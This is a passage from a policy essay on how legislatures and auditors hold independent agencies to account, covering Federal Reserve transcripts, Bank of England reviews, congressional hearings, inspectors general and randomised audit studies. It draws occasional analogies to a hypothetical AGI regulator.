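Buiter and Issing had little evidence about how publicity changes a meeting, although the Federal Reserve had by then accidentally produced some. Its staff had been taping meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Most members did not realise that the staff also kept typed transcripts. In 1993 Henry González, who chaired the House Banking Committee, pressed the Federal Reserve for fuller records. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the transcripts existed, and the Open Market Committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

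Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their words would be read. Ellen Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members disagreed with him in discussion about 30% of the time, but only about 7.5% of their formal votes were dissents, so the published votes hid most of the disagreement.

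Meade and David Stasavage then used these records to test the effect of publication. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993. Votes had been public all along, so they studied what members said before voting. Meade and Stasavage argued that members who expect an audience protect their reputations by trying not to look wrong, and that agreeing with a respected chairman is a safe way to do so.

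Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied a longer period in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used the transcripts of 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, and a computer program that sorted members' remarks into 40 topics by which words tended to occur together. They compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that people who had yet to make their reputations would react more strongly to publicity. Comparing only the meetings before and after 1993 would have been misleading, because the economy also changed.

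The newer members prepared more for the discussion of the economy, covering more topics and citing more figures than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. They also conformed more, taking less part in the debate over what the committee should do. Publicity seems to have improved prepared speeches but made it harder for members to think aloud.

To compare the two effects, Hansen and his colleagues measured each member's influence by how much others later talked about the topics that member had raised. The newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the conformity. But influence on a conversation is an indirect measure of its quality, and nobody knows what interest rates the committee would have chosen in private. The comparison also can't detect any change that affected new and experienced members equally.

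The Bank of England tried to combine openness with frank debate. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, reviewed its practices and recommended that it publish transcripts of the meetings where members explain their votes, but leave their earlier, freer discussion unrecorded. The Bank adopted this division and publishes the transcripts after eight years. The delay protects frank debate, but it makes the transcripts almost useless for holding members to account, since most will have left by the time they are published.

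### Questions from legislators and a review from outside

Legislators seem to ask central bankers about the right things. In *Central banks in parliaments* (2020), Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet analysed the text of hearings with the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve between 1999 and 2019, and found that each bank's legal objectives were the main influence on the topics. Hearings concentrated less on price stability when unemployment was high, and their tone was more negative when inflation was further from the bank's aim. These are correlations in the wording, so they cannot show that hostile questions changed interest rates.

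Legislators still struggle to check the technical work behind an answer. MPs could see that the Bank of England's forecasts had gone badly wrong in 2021 and 2022, but they could not easily examine the models to learn why. In 2023 the Bank's own governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to investigate.

Bernanke's report, published in April 2024, made twelve recommendations. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, though other central banks and private forecasters had also struggled. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools, finding that some of the software was badly out of date, the main economic model had serious shortcomings, and staff spent too much time on makeshift repairs. He advised the Bank to drop its "fan charts", which showed a range of likely outcomes as widening coloured bands, and to publish alternative scenarios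 instead.

An outside expert with access to the Bank's staff and models had found faults that a decade of published forecasts had not revealed. The Bank acted on the expert's advice, and its April 2026 report contained three scenarios for energy prices and their effects. In the most pessimistic scenario, which Ormerod described, oil stayed at $130 a barrel for the rest of the year and inflation peaked at 6%.

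Scenarios show uncertainty better than a single forecast does, but they can be harder to judge against what happens. When inflation reached 11.1%, the Bank could not explain away its single forecast of 4–5%. If it publishes three paths, one of them will probably turn out roughly right. Scenarios therefore help outsiders most when the committee also says what it would do in each, because outsiders can then compare its later decisions with its plans. The Bank told MPs in late 2026 that it might publish a strategy statement explaining how it responds to shocks, according to UA.News' *Bank of England defends its independence ahead of parliamentary review*.

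### Why explanation works for interest rates

Requiring a central bank to explain its interest rate decisions can replace much of the control over them, partly because the bank's goal is a number that someone outside the bank measures. Without such a goal, the bank could answer every complaint by saying that it had been pursuing something else. Even the 2% target leaves some room for this, as the argument over the "medium term" shows.

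New inflation figures also come out every month, and the Bank's committee meets eight times a year, so a bad run soon becomes visible. But a change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect, and by then a war or a harvest may have affected prices too. Because nobody can tell from the figures alone whether the committee was at fault, the governor has to explain why inflation missed the target as well as report that it did.

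The committee can reverse most of its mistakes. If it raises rates in November and regrets the decision, it can lower them at its next meeting. The reversal won't save a firm that has already gone bankrupt, but one mistaken quarter-point change does limited harm, and explaining a decision afterward can still improve the next one.

Finally, many people outside the bank can check its reasoning. Universities, newspapers and commercial banks employ economists who work from largely the same data, and investors bet on the committee's next move. In September 2026 market prices implied almost four interest rate rises over the following year, while Bailey said the outlook was too uncertain to judge. With so many rival forecasts to draw on, a committee of MPs doesn't need to do its own economic analysis.

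Quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds, lacks some of these features. Economists disagree about how much it raises output and inflation. It is also slow to undo. The Bank of England began buying in 2009 and plans to finish unwinding its purchases by the end of 2034. The public finances bear any losses, because the Treasury insures the Bank against them (Bank of England, 2026). The government has kept more control over quantitative easing than over interest rates. Ministers authorised the maximum size of the purchases, and in her remit Reeves told the committee to work with the government on arrangements for any purchases that favour particular markets. The Treasury would want a say in any scheme that could cost it billions, so this is only modest evidence that politicians keep more control where explanation is weaker. An agency whose decisions are rare, secret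 or final, as an AGI authority's might be, would have even fewer of the features that make explanation work for interest rates.

British inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank of England gained its independence in 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). These averages cannot show how much of the improvement came from the Bank explaining its decisions. Inflation had already fallen by 1997, the government had introduced an inflation target in 1992, and inflation fell in many other countries too. Independence, the open letters and published votes also arrived at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

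### The control that legislatures keep

Some scholars doubt that explanation has replaced political control of central banks. In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel argued that Congress and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) depend on each other. They tracked bills about the Fed since 1947 and found that members of Congress introduced more of them when the economy was doing badly. Politicians blame the Fed for a crisis, then rewrite the law that governs it, often giving it new powers along with new restrictions. After the financial crisis of 2008, for example, Congress restricted the Fed's power to make emergency loans to individual firms and ordered an audit of the loans it had made.

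On this view, the Federal Reserve explains itself so thoroughly in part because Congress can change its powers. Legislators use testimony to judge whether they need to act, and because they might, the chairman has reason to take their questions seriously. Binder and Spindel's evidence shows Congress's influence over the bank's powers more clearly than over its individual decisions. Most bills fail, and Congress cannot rewrite a statute in time for the next meeting on interest rates.

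Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew a similar conclusion in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that legislatures should insulate an agency only if they can state a clear objective and monitor the results, and that they should keep major choices about who gains and who loses for themselves. Central bankers then answer for how they run the system, while legislators answer to voters for whether the system should exist. The Treasury Committee is doing part of the legislators' job in the inquiry it opened in September 2026. It is examining whether independence has produced better outcomes, whether the remit needs to change and whether the Bank's improvements since Bernanke's review have worked.

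British ministers have kept more control than "independence" suggests. They choose most of the committee's members, and the Chancellor sets its remit every year, whereas the Bank told MPs that other countries review theirs perhaps every five years. The Bank of England Act 1998 also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but these lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. No government has used this power. If one did, it would have to do so publicly and defend the decision in Parliament, much as Majone thought politicians should when they overrule an agency.

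The European Central Bank is the least subject to this control. The European Parliament can question the bank's president but cannot change the bank's mandate, because a treaty sets it. Tucker's division of labour works poorly there, because the legislators who hear the account have almost no power to act on it. Buiter's demand for fuller publication therefore applies more strongly to the European Central Bank than to a bank whose statute a legislature could easily amend.

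## Legislative hearings and mandated reports: do they change what agencies do?

A central banker who testifies usually has to explain a published number, such as the inflation rate. Most agencies have no such number, so legislators have to find out what an agency did before they can judge it. Legislators overseeing a road safety regulator, for example, can question its officials at a hearing or pass a law that requires it to send them reports.

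Ban and Hill (2025) point out in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* that almost all research on hearings examines when legislators hold them, not whether they work. The little evidence on their effects comes mainly from the US Congress.

### How a hearing works

According to Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), normally only the chair of a committee or subcommittee can call a congressional hearing. Two members are enough to hold one in the House of Representatives, and one is enough in most Senate committees. The minority party has no right to call a hearing or issue a subpoena, though its members can question the witnesses and, in the House, bring some of their own. An agency that the majority wants to protect may therefore never have to appear.

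Most officials come when a committee invites them. If one refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, and anyone who ignores it risks a citation for contempt of Congress. Knowingly making a materially false statement is a crime even if the witness is not under oath. A witness can refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but a full committee can compel them with a two-thirds vote and a court order protecting the witness from prosecution. Committees can also decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege. The main limits are that an inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, which the Supreme Court interprets broadly, and that the committee must explain how its questions relate to the subject.

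These powers are weaker against an official the president supports. A president can claim "executive privilege", a right to keep some internal communications confidential, and criminal prosecutions for contempt depend on the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a gun-trafficking investigation. President Obama had claimed privilege over them, and the Justice Department, which Holder led, declined to prosecute him.

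The committee holding a hearing cannot order the agency to do anything. Its members can propose a new law or a smaller budget, but either needs the approval of Congress and usually the president.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot examine everything an agency does, so they have to choose where to look. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On a police patrol, legislators inspect an agency's work on their own initiative. With a fire alarm, they rely on the people affected to tell them when something has gone wrong. In the dairy case, forty people with food poisoning set off an alarm. It would have been a patrol if a committee had asked about the length of inspections before anyone fell ill.

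McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected prefer alarms, which direct them to problems that voters and interest groups already care about. On this view, a committee that holds few hearings is not necessarily neglecting its job.

An alarm works only if somebody notices the problem and a legislator then decides to act. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew much less about legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that bring them complaints.

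Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, fails when an agency is secretive and its work is technical. The Central Intelligence Agency opened Americans' letters for about twenty years, and the people who wrote them didn't know they had anything to complain about. The Senate began a major investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975, after a newspaper had exposed domestic spying. Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees, in effect adding patrols, or routine monitoring, because fire alarms had failed.

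Secrecy also skews which complaints reach legislators. If an AGI authority refused a company a licence, the company would know at once and could complain to its allies in the legislature. If the authority approved a dangerous model on the basis of secret tests, the people at risk would not know. Legislators who relied on complaints would hear much more about decisions that were too strict than about decisions that were too lax.

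Patrols can overcome secrecy if legislators have the right to see an agency's files, but legislators still need someone who understands the files. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) reported that some scholars assumed expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, while others assumed oversight was enough to prevent this. Both assumptions were about what legislators can learn, which depends on the subject and on the staff who help them.

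### Whether problems come back after a hearing

In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to create a system for collecting and analysing accident claims. The agency was slow to do so, and in January 2002 an inspector general criticised several parts of its work. The next month a House subcommittee questioned the agency's head. Feinstein tracked four of the criticisms.

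| | Legislators raised it at the hearing | Legislators did not press it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency fixed it** | The claims system was late | Analysts made inconsistent decisions about recalls |
| **Problem continued** | A rule on tyre-pressure warnings was late | The work cost more than planned |

The agency's progress after the hearing did not closely follow members' complaints. It finished the first phase of the claims system within nine months and issued the first recall based on the data in 2004, which on its own would suggest that the subcommittee had succeeded. Members had complained just as loudly about the tyre-pressure rule, but it was still unfinished in September 2004 because a court had struck down the agency's first attempt. The agency also addressed the inconsistent recall decisions without any pressure from members, by having analysts check one another's work, a fairly easy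 reform for an office with eight analysts.

To find out whether hearings make a difference in general, Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012. These were criticisms in reports by inspectors general, lists of major challenges published by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each infraction, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing within twelve months and whether the agency drew the same kind of criticism the following year.

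Hearings followed 5,202 of the infractions. Feinstein matched each one with an infraction that Congress had ignored, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. The paired infractions were also as similar as possible on nine other features, including press attention and the political distance between the agency, the committee and the full chamber.

Criticisms recurred 33.3% of the time after a hearing and 40.9% of the time without one, a relative reduction of 18.5%. The reduction was about the same whether one party controlled both the House and the presidency or control was divided. For the most politically prominent infractions, the reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error included zero.

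The main weakness is that Feinstein counted criticisms rather than observing what agencies did. An editorial writer might drop a subject once Congress has taken it up, even if the agency has changed nothing. Feinstein also sorted problems and hearings into 42 broad subjects, so a new problem could count as the return of an old one, and a hearing on one matter could count as a hearing on another. He could not measure how much donors, interest groups or individual legislators cared about a problem.

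### A quarter-trillion dollars of wrong payments

Ban and Hill chose improper payments as their measure of conduct because they could compare them across agencies. These are payments an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefits for a fraudster. Federal agencies made $247 billion of them in fiscal year 2022. Both parties want the figure to fall, so policy disagreement does not easily explain a lack of progress.

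Agencies estimate their error rates by auditing samples of past payments. Ban and Hill gathered these rates for 2000 to 2021 and compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not. Their basic model was:

*error rate = the agency's usual rate + the effect of that year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since the last hearing) + chance*

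Here β is the immediate effect of a hearing and γ is the change with each year afterwards. γ was expected to be negative, because an agency needs time to train its staff and replace its software.

γ was about −0.1 percentage points a year for whole agencies and about −0.17 for individual programmes. Error rates seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, although the estimate for agencies was very uncertain. After reading the transcripts, Ban and Hill concluded that officials had probably started looking harder for bad payments and found more of them.

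These are small improvements. The average error rate was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. A federal highway programme made $697 million of improper payments in 2021, and cutting its error rate by 0.2 points would have removed about $99 million of them. The White House's budget office has called a one-point fall in one year a success.

The estimates also depend on the method. When Ban and Hill assumed that a hearing causes a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, the estimated effect was much larger, at about 1.5 points. When they used a newer technique that avoids a known bias in this kind of comparison, they found no substantial effect, but the margin of error was wide. The most reasonable reading is that hearings cause a small reduction, though the data are also consistent with none.

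Ban and Hill thought improper payments should be a favourable case for hearings, because Congress and the agencies want the same thing. If hearings achieve little here, they may achieve less when an agency disagrees with its overseers. But some of the errors occur because applicants lack documents or the agency cannot obtain records, and even willing officials can't fix those problems quickly. Hearings might work better on a decision that the agency's head could change immediately.

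Legislators also write to agencies, much more often than they hold hearings. Ban and Hill searched the records of 34,419 contacts between members of Congress and eleven agencies from 2005 to 2014 and found only 80 about payment problems. They cite earlier studies by the political scientists Kenneth Lowande and Melinda Ritchie, who found that the interests of constituents and districts drive most of these contacts. But the eleven agencies did not include the health department or the Treasury, which have some of the largest improper payments. The counts also show only what members asked for, so a letter about one voter's missing benefit may work very well without the counts showing it.

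### Committees choose their cases

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because committees do not pick agencies at random. If they mostly hold hearings on agencies that are about to improve anyway, the hearings will look effective even if they do nothing.

MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found signs of this kind of selection. They counted the days of oversight hearings in each chamber from 1947 to 2010. A chamber held about 85 more days of hearings a year (about 28% more) when its majority party had just gained the presidency than under longer-running one-party control. The increase was larger when the other party had previously held the presidency for a long time. In separate data for 1999 to 2011, committees in these periods concentrated on agencies whose outlook was close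 to their own.

MacDonald and McGrath argued that committees were trying to undo the previous president's policies with the help of his successor's appointees. Under President Reagan, for example, an appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sharply reduced enforcement of antidiscrimination laws without any change in the law. After 1993, a Democratic committee that wanted more enforcement could ask a Democratic appointee for it. The agency might well have changed course without a hearing. MacDonald and McGrath acknowledged having no direct evidence that agencies changed policy in response to hearings. They measured when hearings took place and inferred the committees' purpose from the pattern.

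Committees also choose to hold hearings on agencies that have reason to resist them. McGrath's *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (2013) argues that committees hold hearings mainly when an agency's preferences differ from theirs and they can do so with little effort. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* describes research covering 1898 to 2014, which found that House committees investigated the executive more aggressively when the other party held the presidency. Agencies serving a president from the other party have good reason to resist. Hearings on these agencies would look less effective than hearings on a random set of agencies, so selection could hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

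Ban and Hill found no sign that recent changes in agencies' error rates predicted which agencies would have to testify. This makes it less likely that committees were picking agencies that were already improving, but committees may still have known something the rates did not yet reflect. Feinstein's matching has a similar limit, because he could match infractions on press coverage but not on how easy they were to fix. Agencies might have fixed the easier ones even without a hearing.

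Agencies without hearings also received attention from Congress. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than researchers had assumed. Committee staff may have pressed an official by telephone even if the official's agency never appeared at a hearing. Feinstein's and Ban and Hill's estimates therefore measure the effect of a hearing beyond that of other oversight and of agencies' knowledge that Congress could hold a hearing at any time.

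### Reports that the law requires

A report is mandated when a clause in a statute requires an agency to report on a subject to Congress or particular committees, usually by a certain date. The agency writes the report, and other officials in the executive branch may edit it before legislators see it. Secret material can go in a classified annex. The statute seldom sets a penalty for lateness, though Congress sometimes withholds part of a budget until a report arrives.

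The Clerk of the House publishes a list of the thousands of reports that agencies owe Congress. Adding to the list is easier than shortening it. A 1995 law ended many recurring reports unless Congress chose to keep them, and Congress then kept a good number. Since 2010, agencies have had to identify reports that they consider outdated or duplicative. A 2022 law requires a public website for most reports to Congress, so journalists and campaigners can read reports that committee members may not have read.

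There are few reliable figures on how many reports arrive late or how many are read. The Government Accountability Office found that only half of agencies fully complied with the rules for reporting improper payments in fiscal year 2021, as Ban and Hill note. Congress has followed improper payments closely for two decades, and compliance may well be worse on subjects it no longer follows.

Required reporting also led to action in one case involving improper payments. A 1994 law required the major departments to prepare audited financial statements. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed nine of the audits for 1998, it found $19.1 billion in improper payments and concluded that the real total was much higher. The Senate held a hearing, and Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required agencies to look for these payments, try to recover some of them and report on their progress.

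Much of what followed was more reporting. Rules that the White House's budget office issued in 2010 required a report to the budget director when a high-priority programme missed its targets two years in a row. Typical error rates were no lower in 2020 than in 2003. Ban and Hill doubted that more information would help, since Congress already knew how large the problem was. The early audits were valuable because they revealed something legislators did not know, whereas another report on a known problem mainly confirms that it still exists.

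### What gives a hearing its force

Feinstein argued that agencies respond to hearings because Congress might otherwise punish them by passing a law. A committee can hold a hearing, but only the full Congress can pass the law. He found that hearings were more likely when a committee's political views were close to those of its chamber, which makes the threat of a law more credible. A committee with unusual views may keep quiet about an agency's failings for fear that Congress will respond with a law the committee dislikes.

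This helps explain when committees hold hearings, but it does not prove that officials comply because they fear legislation. Feinstein accepted that officials might just dislike public criticism, or that an agency might promote people who then change its practices. Ban and Hill's interviews suggest that publicity matters. One committee's chief oversight counsel told them that "when we yell at the [agency], it actually does matter". Other research they cite found that hearings can reduce a president's approval rating, which gives him a reason to make an agency change. This presidential pressure should be weaker on an agency whose leaders he cannot dismiss.

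Congress does sometimes carry out its threat to legislate. The Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* reports that a 2023 law adopted many of the recommendations from a Senate investigation of the American organ transplant network, including more competition for the network's contracts. A hearing alone could not have changed the rules for those contracts. Experts had forecast that the investigators' recommendations would allow 28,000 more transplants a year.

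Legislation worked no better than hearings at reducing improper payments. The average error rate fell from about 5% in 2009 to 3.75% in 2013, after a presidential order and a new law, but it later rose again. There was no similar fall after the laws of 2012 and 2019. The power to legislate adds little when legislators do not know what law would solve the problem.

None of these studies can show what hearings achieve on their own, because Congress could always use its power over budgets and statutes too. Hearings with the European Central Bank would be a better test, because the European Parliament has very little power over the bank.

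The evidence suggests that a hearing can make an agency give a known problem more attention, and sometimes reduce the problem. The threat of legislation probably contributes, but nobody has separated its effect from that of public embarrassment. The figures may overstate how well hearings work on insulated agencies, because most of the improper payments came from ordinary departments that depend on Congress for money. An agency with its own funding has less to fear from a committee. If an AGI authority had its own funding and testified about dangerous models behind closed doors, it would also avoid public pressure, and the committee would have to rely mainly on its ability to get a law passed.

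## Inspectors general, auditors and mandate reviews

Committees rarely discover an agency's failings on their own. The subcommittee that questioned the head of the road safety agency in 2002 was following up on an inspector general's report from the month before. Congress passed its laws on improper payments after its own auditor added up the errors in nine sets of accounts. The inspector general and the auditor both had a legal right to see files that the agencies would not have handed over voluntarily.

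### An investigator inside the agency

An inspector general is an official who audits and investigates an agency from within. Congress created the modern system in 1978, after Watergate. Wilhelm (2022), in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, counted 74 of them. The President appoints those in the large departments, with the Senate's consent. In 31 mostly smaller bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission, the agency's own leaders appoint the inspector general.

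Suppose the food agency had an inspector general on the American model. He could demand the inspection records for the dairy and every email about the shorter visits, and he could subpoena documents from the dairy itself. He could not order the agency to bring back the longer visits. He would write a report with recommendations, and the head of the agency would reply. Twice a year he would give her a summary of his work, which she would have to pass to Congress within 30 days. She could add comments but could not change his text. If he reported an especially serious problem to her, she would have to send that report to Congress within seven days.

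An agency head has general supervision of the inspector general but in most agencies may not stop an investigation. In a few, such as the Defense Department, the head can stop one to protect national security but must then tell Congress.

Inspectors general report to both their agency and Congress, a dual mission that the Congressional Research Service (2023) said requires a balance. An inspector general who gets on well with the agency may be lenient with it, but staff will tell less to one they regard as an enemy.

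An inspector general's access to records also depends on the agency's willingness to obey the law. From 2010, the FBI withheld some files from the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2015 the department's own lawyers ruled on the dispute, although the department was a party to it. They concluded that his right to see "all records" did not always cover material from wiretaps, grand juries and credit checks. Congress amended the law in 2016 to give inspectors general access to such material unless another statute expressly limited it.

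### Auditors from outside

Most countries also have a supreme audit institution, a body outside the executive branch that examines public spending. The American one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921 as part of the legislative branch. The European Court of Auditors examines the European Union's spending.

These bodies carry out financial audits, which check whether the accounts are accurate and the spending was lawful, and performance audits, which check whether the spending achieved anything. Both are needed because an agency can keep accurate accounts and still waste its money. A financial audit can also find that the accounts are accurate but some of the spending was unlawful. The European Court of Auditors has approved the EU's accounts as reliable every year since 2007, but it estimated that 5.6% of EU spending in 2023 broke the rules.

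According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, 96% of its audit resources that year went to work that Congress had requested or required. An agency that interests no committee may therefore wait a long time for an audit.

Legislatures have also kept auditors away from some expert judgements. American law bars GAO from auditing the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. The European auditors may examine only the "operational efficiency" of the European Central Bank's management. When they studied its supervision of failing banks, the ECB refused them important documents, as they reported in 2018. The two institutions signed an agreement on access the following year.

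Auditors can review secret programmes. GAO briefs the congressional defence committees orally on highly classified aircraft, missiles and space programmes, and claims that one of these assessments led the Defense Department to make changes worth about $4 billion. An AGI authority could likewise admit auditors with security clearances, although the public would have to take their results on trust, as it does GAO's $4 billion figure.

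### What happens to the recommendations

Auditors can only recommend, so they track how often agencies do what they suggest. GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77% of its past recommendations by the end of fiscal year 2025, up from 70% the previous year but below the target of 80%.

GAO had changed the measure behind this apparent strong recovery. Through 2024 it gave agencies four years to act before it counted, and in 2025 it gave them five, explaining that problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies. Four years before 2024 and five years before 2025 are both 2020, so the two figures appear to cover the same recommendations, with an extra year to carry them out in the 2025 figure. On the four-year measure, the rate had fallen from 77% in 2020 to 70% in 2024.

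Such rates flatter both the agency and the auditor for other reasons too:

- The auditor writes the recommendations and decides whether the agency has carried them out. An auditor who wants a high score can recommend things that the agency already plans to do.
- A new form counts as much as a new policy. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reported in August that NASA had made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO considered a priority.
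- Some rates include half-finished work. In GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, Congress and agencies had "fully or partially" addressed 77% of its proposals on duplicated programmes, but only 72% fully.
- A closed case is not always a success. GAO has closed nearly 80% of the more than 1,150 proposals it has made to Congress since 2000, but it also closes proposals that events have overtaken.

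An agency may also carry out a recommendation fully without improving anything. GAO tries to meet this objection by estimating the financial benefits of its work. It put them at $62.7 billion in 2025, or about $68 for every dollar it spent. The largest item was $16.6 billion that the Small Business Administration saved by refusing ineligible or fraudulent applications for pandemic loans. GAO requires its staff to document how its work caused each benefit, and it takes most estimates from outside sources, often the agency that acted. But nobody knows what the agency would have done without the audit, because there is no similar unaudited agency to compare it with.

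### Digging up roads in Java

Two studies by economists solve this problem by using randomly assigned audits. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken chose some of the villages at random, and their officials learned before building began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

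Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel each road contained. Other staff asked suppliers about local prices and villagers about wages. Olken also had short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost during honest construction. The gap between what a village said it had spent and what its road should have cost was its "missing expenditure".

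About 28% of the money was missing in villages with the usual risk of an audit, and about 19% where an audit was certain. In other villages, Olken invited more residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, sometimes with a form for anonymous comments. This made little difference on average.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money remained unexplained. The auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which seldom lead to prosecution. In villages that expected auditors, officials also found another way to benefit, with more of their relatives getting jobs on the projects.

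### A lottery for Brazilian mayors

From 2003, Brazil's federal government held public lotteries to decide which municipalities its auditors would visit, and some were drawn more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities facing their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. Because a lottery had picked both groups, the earlier audit should have been the only systematic difference between them.

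The auditors found 8% less corruption in the places that had been audited before. Those places were also 20% more likely to see later legal action against corruption, such as a police operation or a conviction.

An audit might have this effect because voters vote out corrupt mayors, because more honest people stand for office, or because mayors fear the courts. Avis and his colleagues built a model of a mayor's choices and fitted it to the data. They concluded that most of the reduction came from the threat of consequences other than losing an election, above all prosecution. The lottery shows that audits reduced the corruption auditors could find, but the explanation for that reduction depends on the model. The count of irregularities is also a weaker measure than Olken's samples, because a mayor who has been audited once may know better what to hide the next time.

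### When the failure is a misjudgement

The Brazilian mechanism, fear of the courts, would have little effect in an expert agency. It can deter an official who bills the state for gravel he never bought, because he knows he is stealing. The head of the food agency thought the shorter visits would protect more people. The threat of an audit would not have deterred her from a mistake she did not know she was making, and no prosecutor would have charged her for it.

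Another Brazilian experiment suggests the same limit. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that a higher risk of an audit reduced corruption in local purchasing, but found no effect on the quality of basic health care.

Audits can push officials towards worse decisions that are easier to defend. *Distortion by Audit* (2017), by Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz, examines purchasing by public bodies in Chile. Auctions there involve more steps than direct purchases from a chosen supplier, so auditors had more to check. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions. A drug regulator whose auditors check paperwork could similarly avoid the procedure that creates the most paperwork.

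Olken's method carries over better than his results. He measured the road again instead of reading the village's accounts. An auditor could send a second inspector to a random sample of dairies the next day and compare the two reports. In an AGI authority, an outside team could repeat some of the safety tests without seeing the first team's conclusions. Officials would know in advance about the repeat tests but could not guess what the second team would find. These are two of the conditions under which Tetlock found that people think more carefully.

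Repeating the work would catch carelessness, but two teams trained the same way may share a wrong idea. Some organisations therefore have an independent evaluation office, which has full access to their files but does not report to their managers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in difficulty and monitors the world economy, set one up in 2001. The office reports to the board that represents the member states.

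In 2011 this office published a study of why the IMF had given so little warning of the financial crisis. The evaluators read internal papers and surveyed the staff. They blamed "groupthink", a shared belief that large rich economies could not suffer such a crisis, and found that economists were reluctant to contradict their superiors. A financial audit would not have uncovered these problems. But the evaluators knew that a crisis had followed, which makes any warning that the staff missed look more obvious than it was. Their report also came more than three years after the crisis began.

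### Asking whether the task is still right

Auditors and inspectors general usually take an agency's mandate as given, whereas a mandate review assesses whether the agency should still be doing its current work and whether it should have its current powers.

The harshest form of mandate review is a sunset clause, under which an agency or a power expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Texas has applied one to most of its state agencies since 1977. Every twelve years or so, a commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each agency, and the legislature must then pass a bill for it to continue. An agency normally continues if politicians do nothing, so a sunset clause forces them to pay attention by making abolition the default.

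A sunset clause also gives power to anyone who can block a bill. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor was using the renewal as leverage in a fight over other laws, including one on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. A sunset clause for an AGI authority would carry the same danger, because a politician could threaten the licensing of powerful AI models to win a fight over other laws.

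Scheduled reviews avoid this, because the agency survives even if nobody acts on the findings. Many of the laws that create EU agencies require the European Commission to evaluate the agency every five years and, in every second evaluation, to consider whether it is still justified. The Commission helps run and fund these agencies, so it is not a disinterested reviewer.

Governments can also appoint outsiders to review an agency's mandate. In 2023 a panel of three experts reviewed the Reserve Bank of Australia and made 51 recommendations. Parliament followed some of the advice and gave a specialist board responsibility for setting interest rates. The panel also wanted to abolish the Treasurer's power to overrule the bank, which no Treasurer had ever used, but Parliament kept a version of it. Mandate reviews openly combine answerability and control, because the agency explains itself, outsiders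 judge the whole arrangement, and elected politicians decide how much control to keep.

### The dismissals of January 2025

All of these examiners need protection from the people they examine. American inspectors general had little. A President could dismiss one for any reason, but had to tell Congress first. In 2020 President Trump dismissed two, saying he had lost confidence in them. One, Michael Atkinson, had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. At least one court had already accepted lost confidence as a sufficient explanation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General*.

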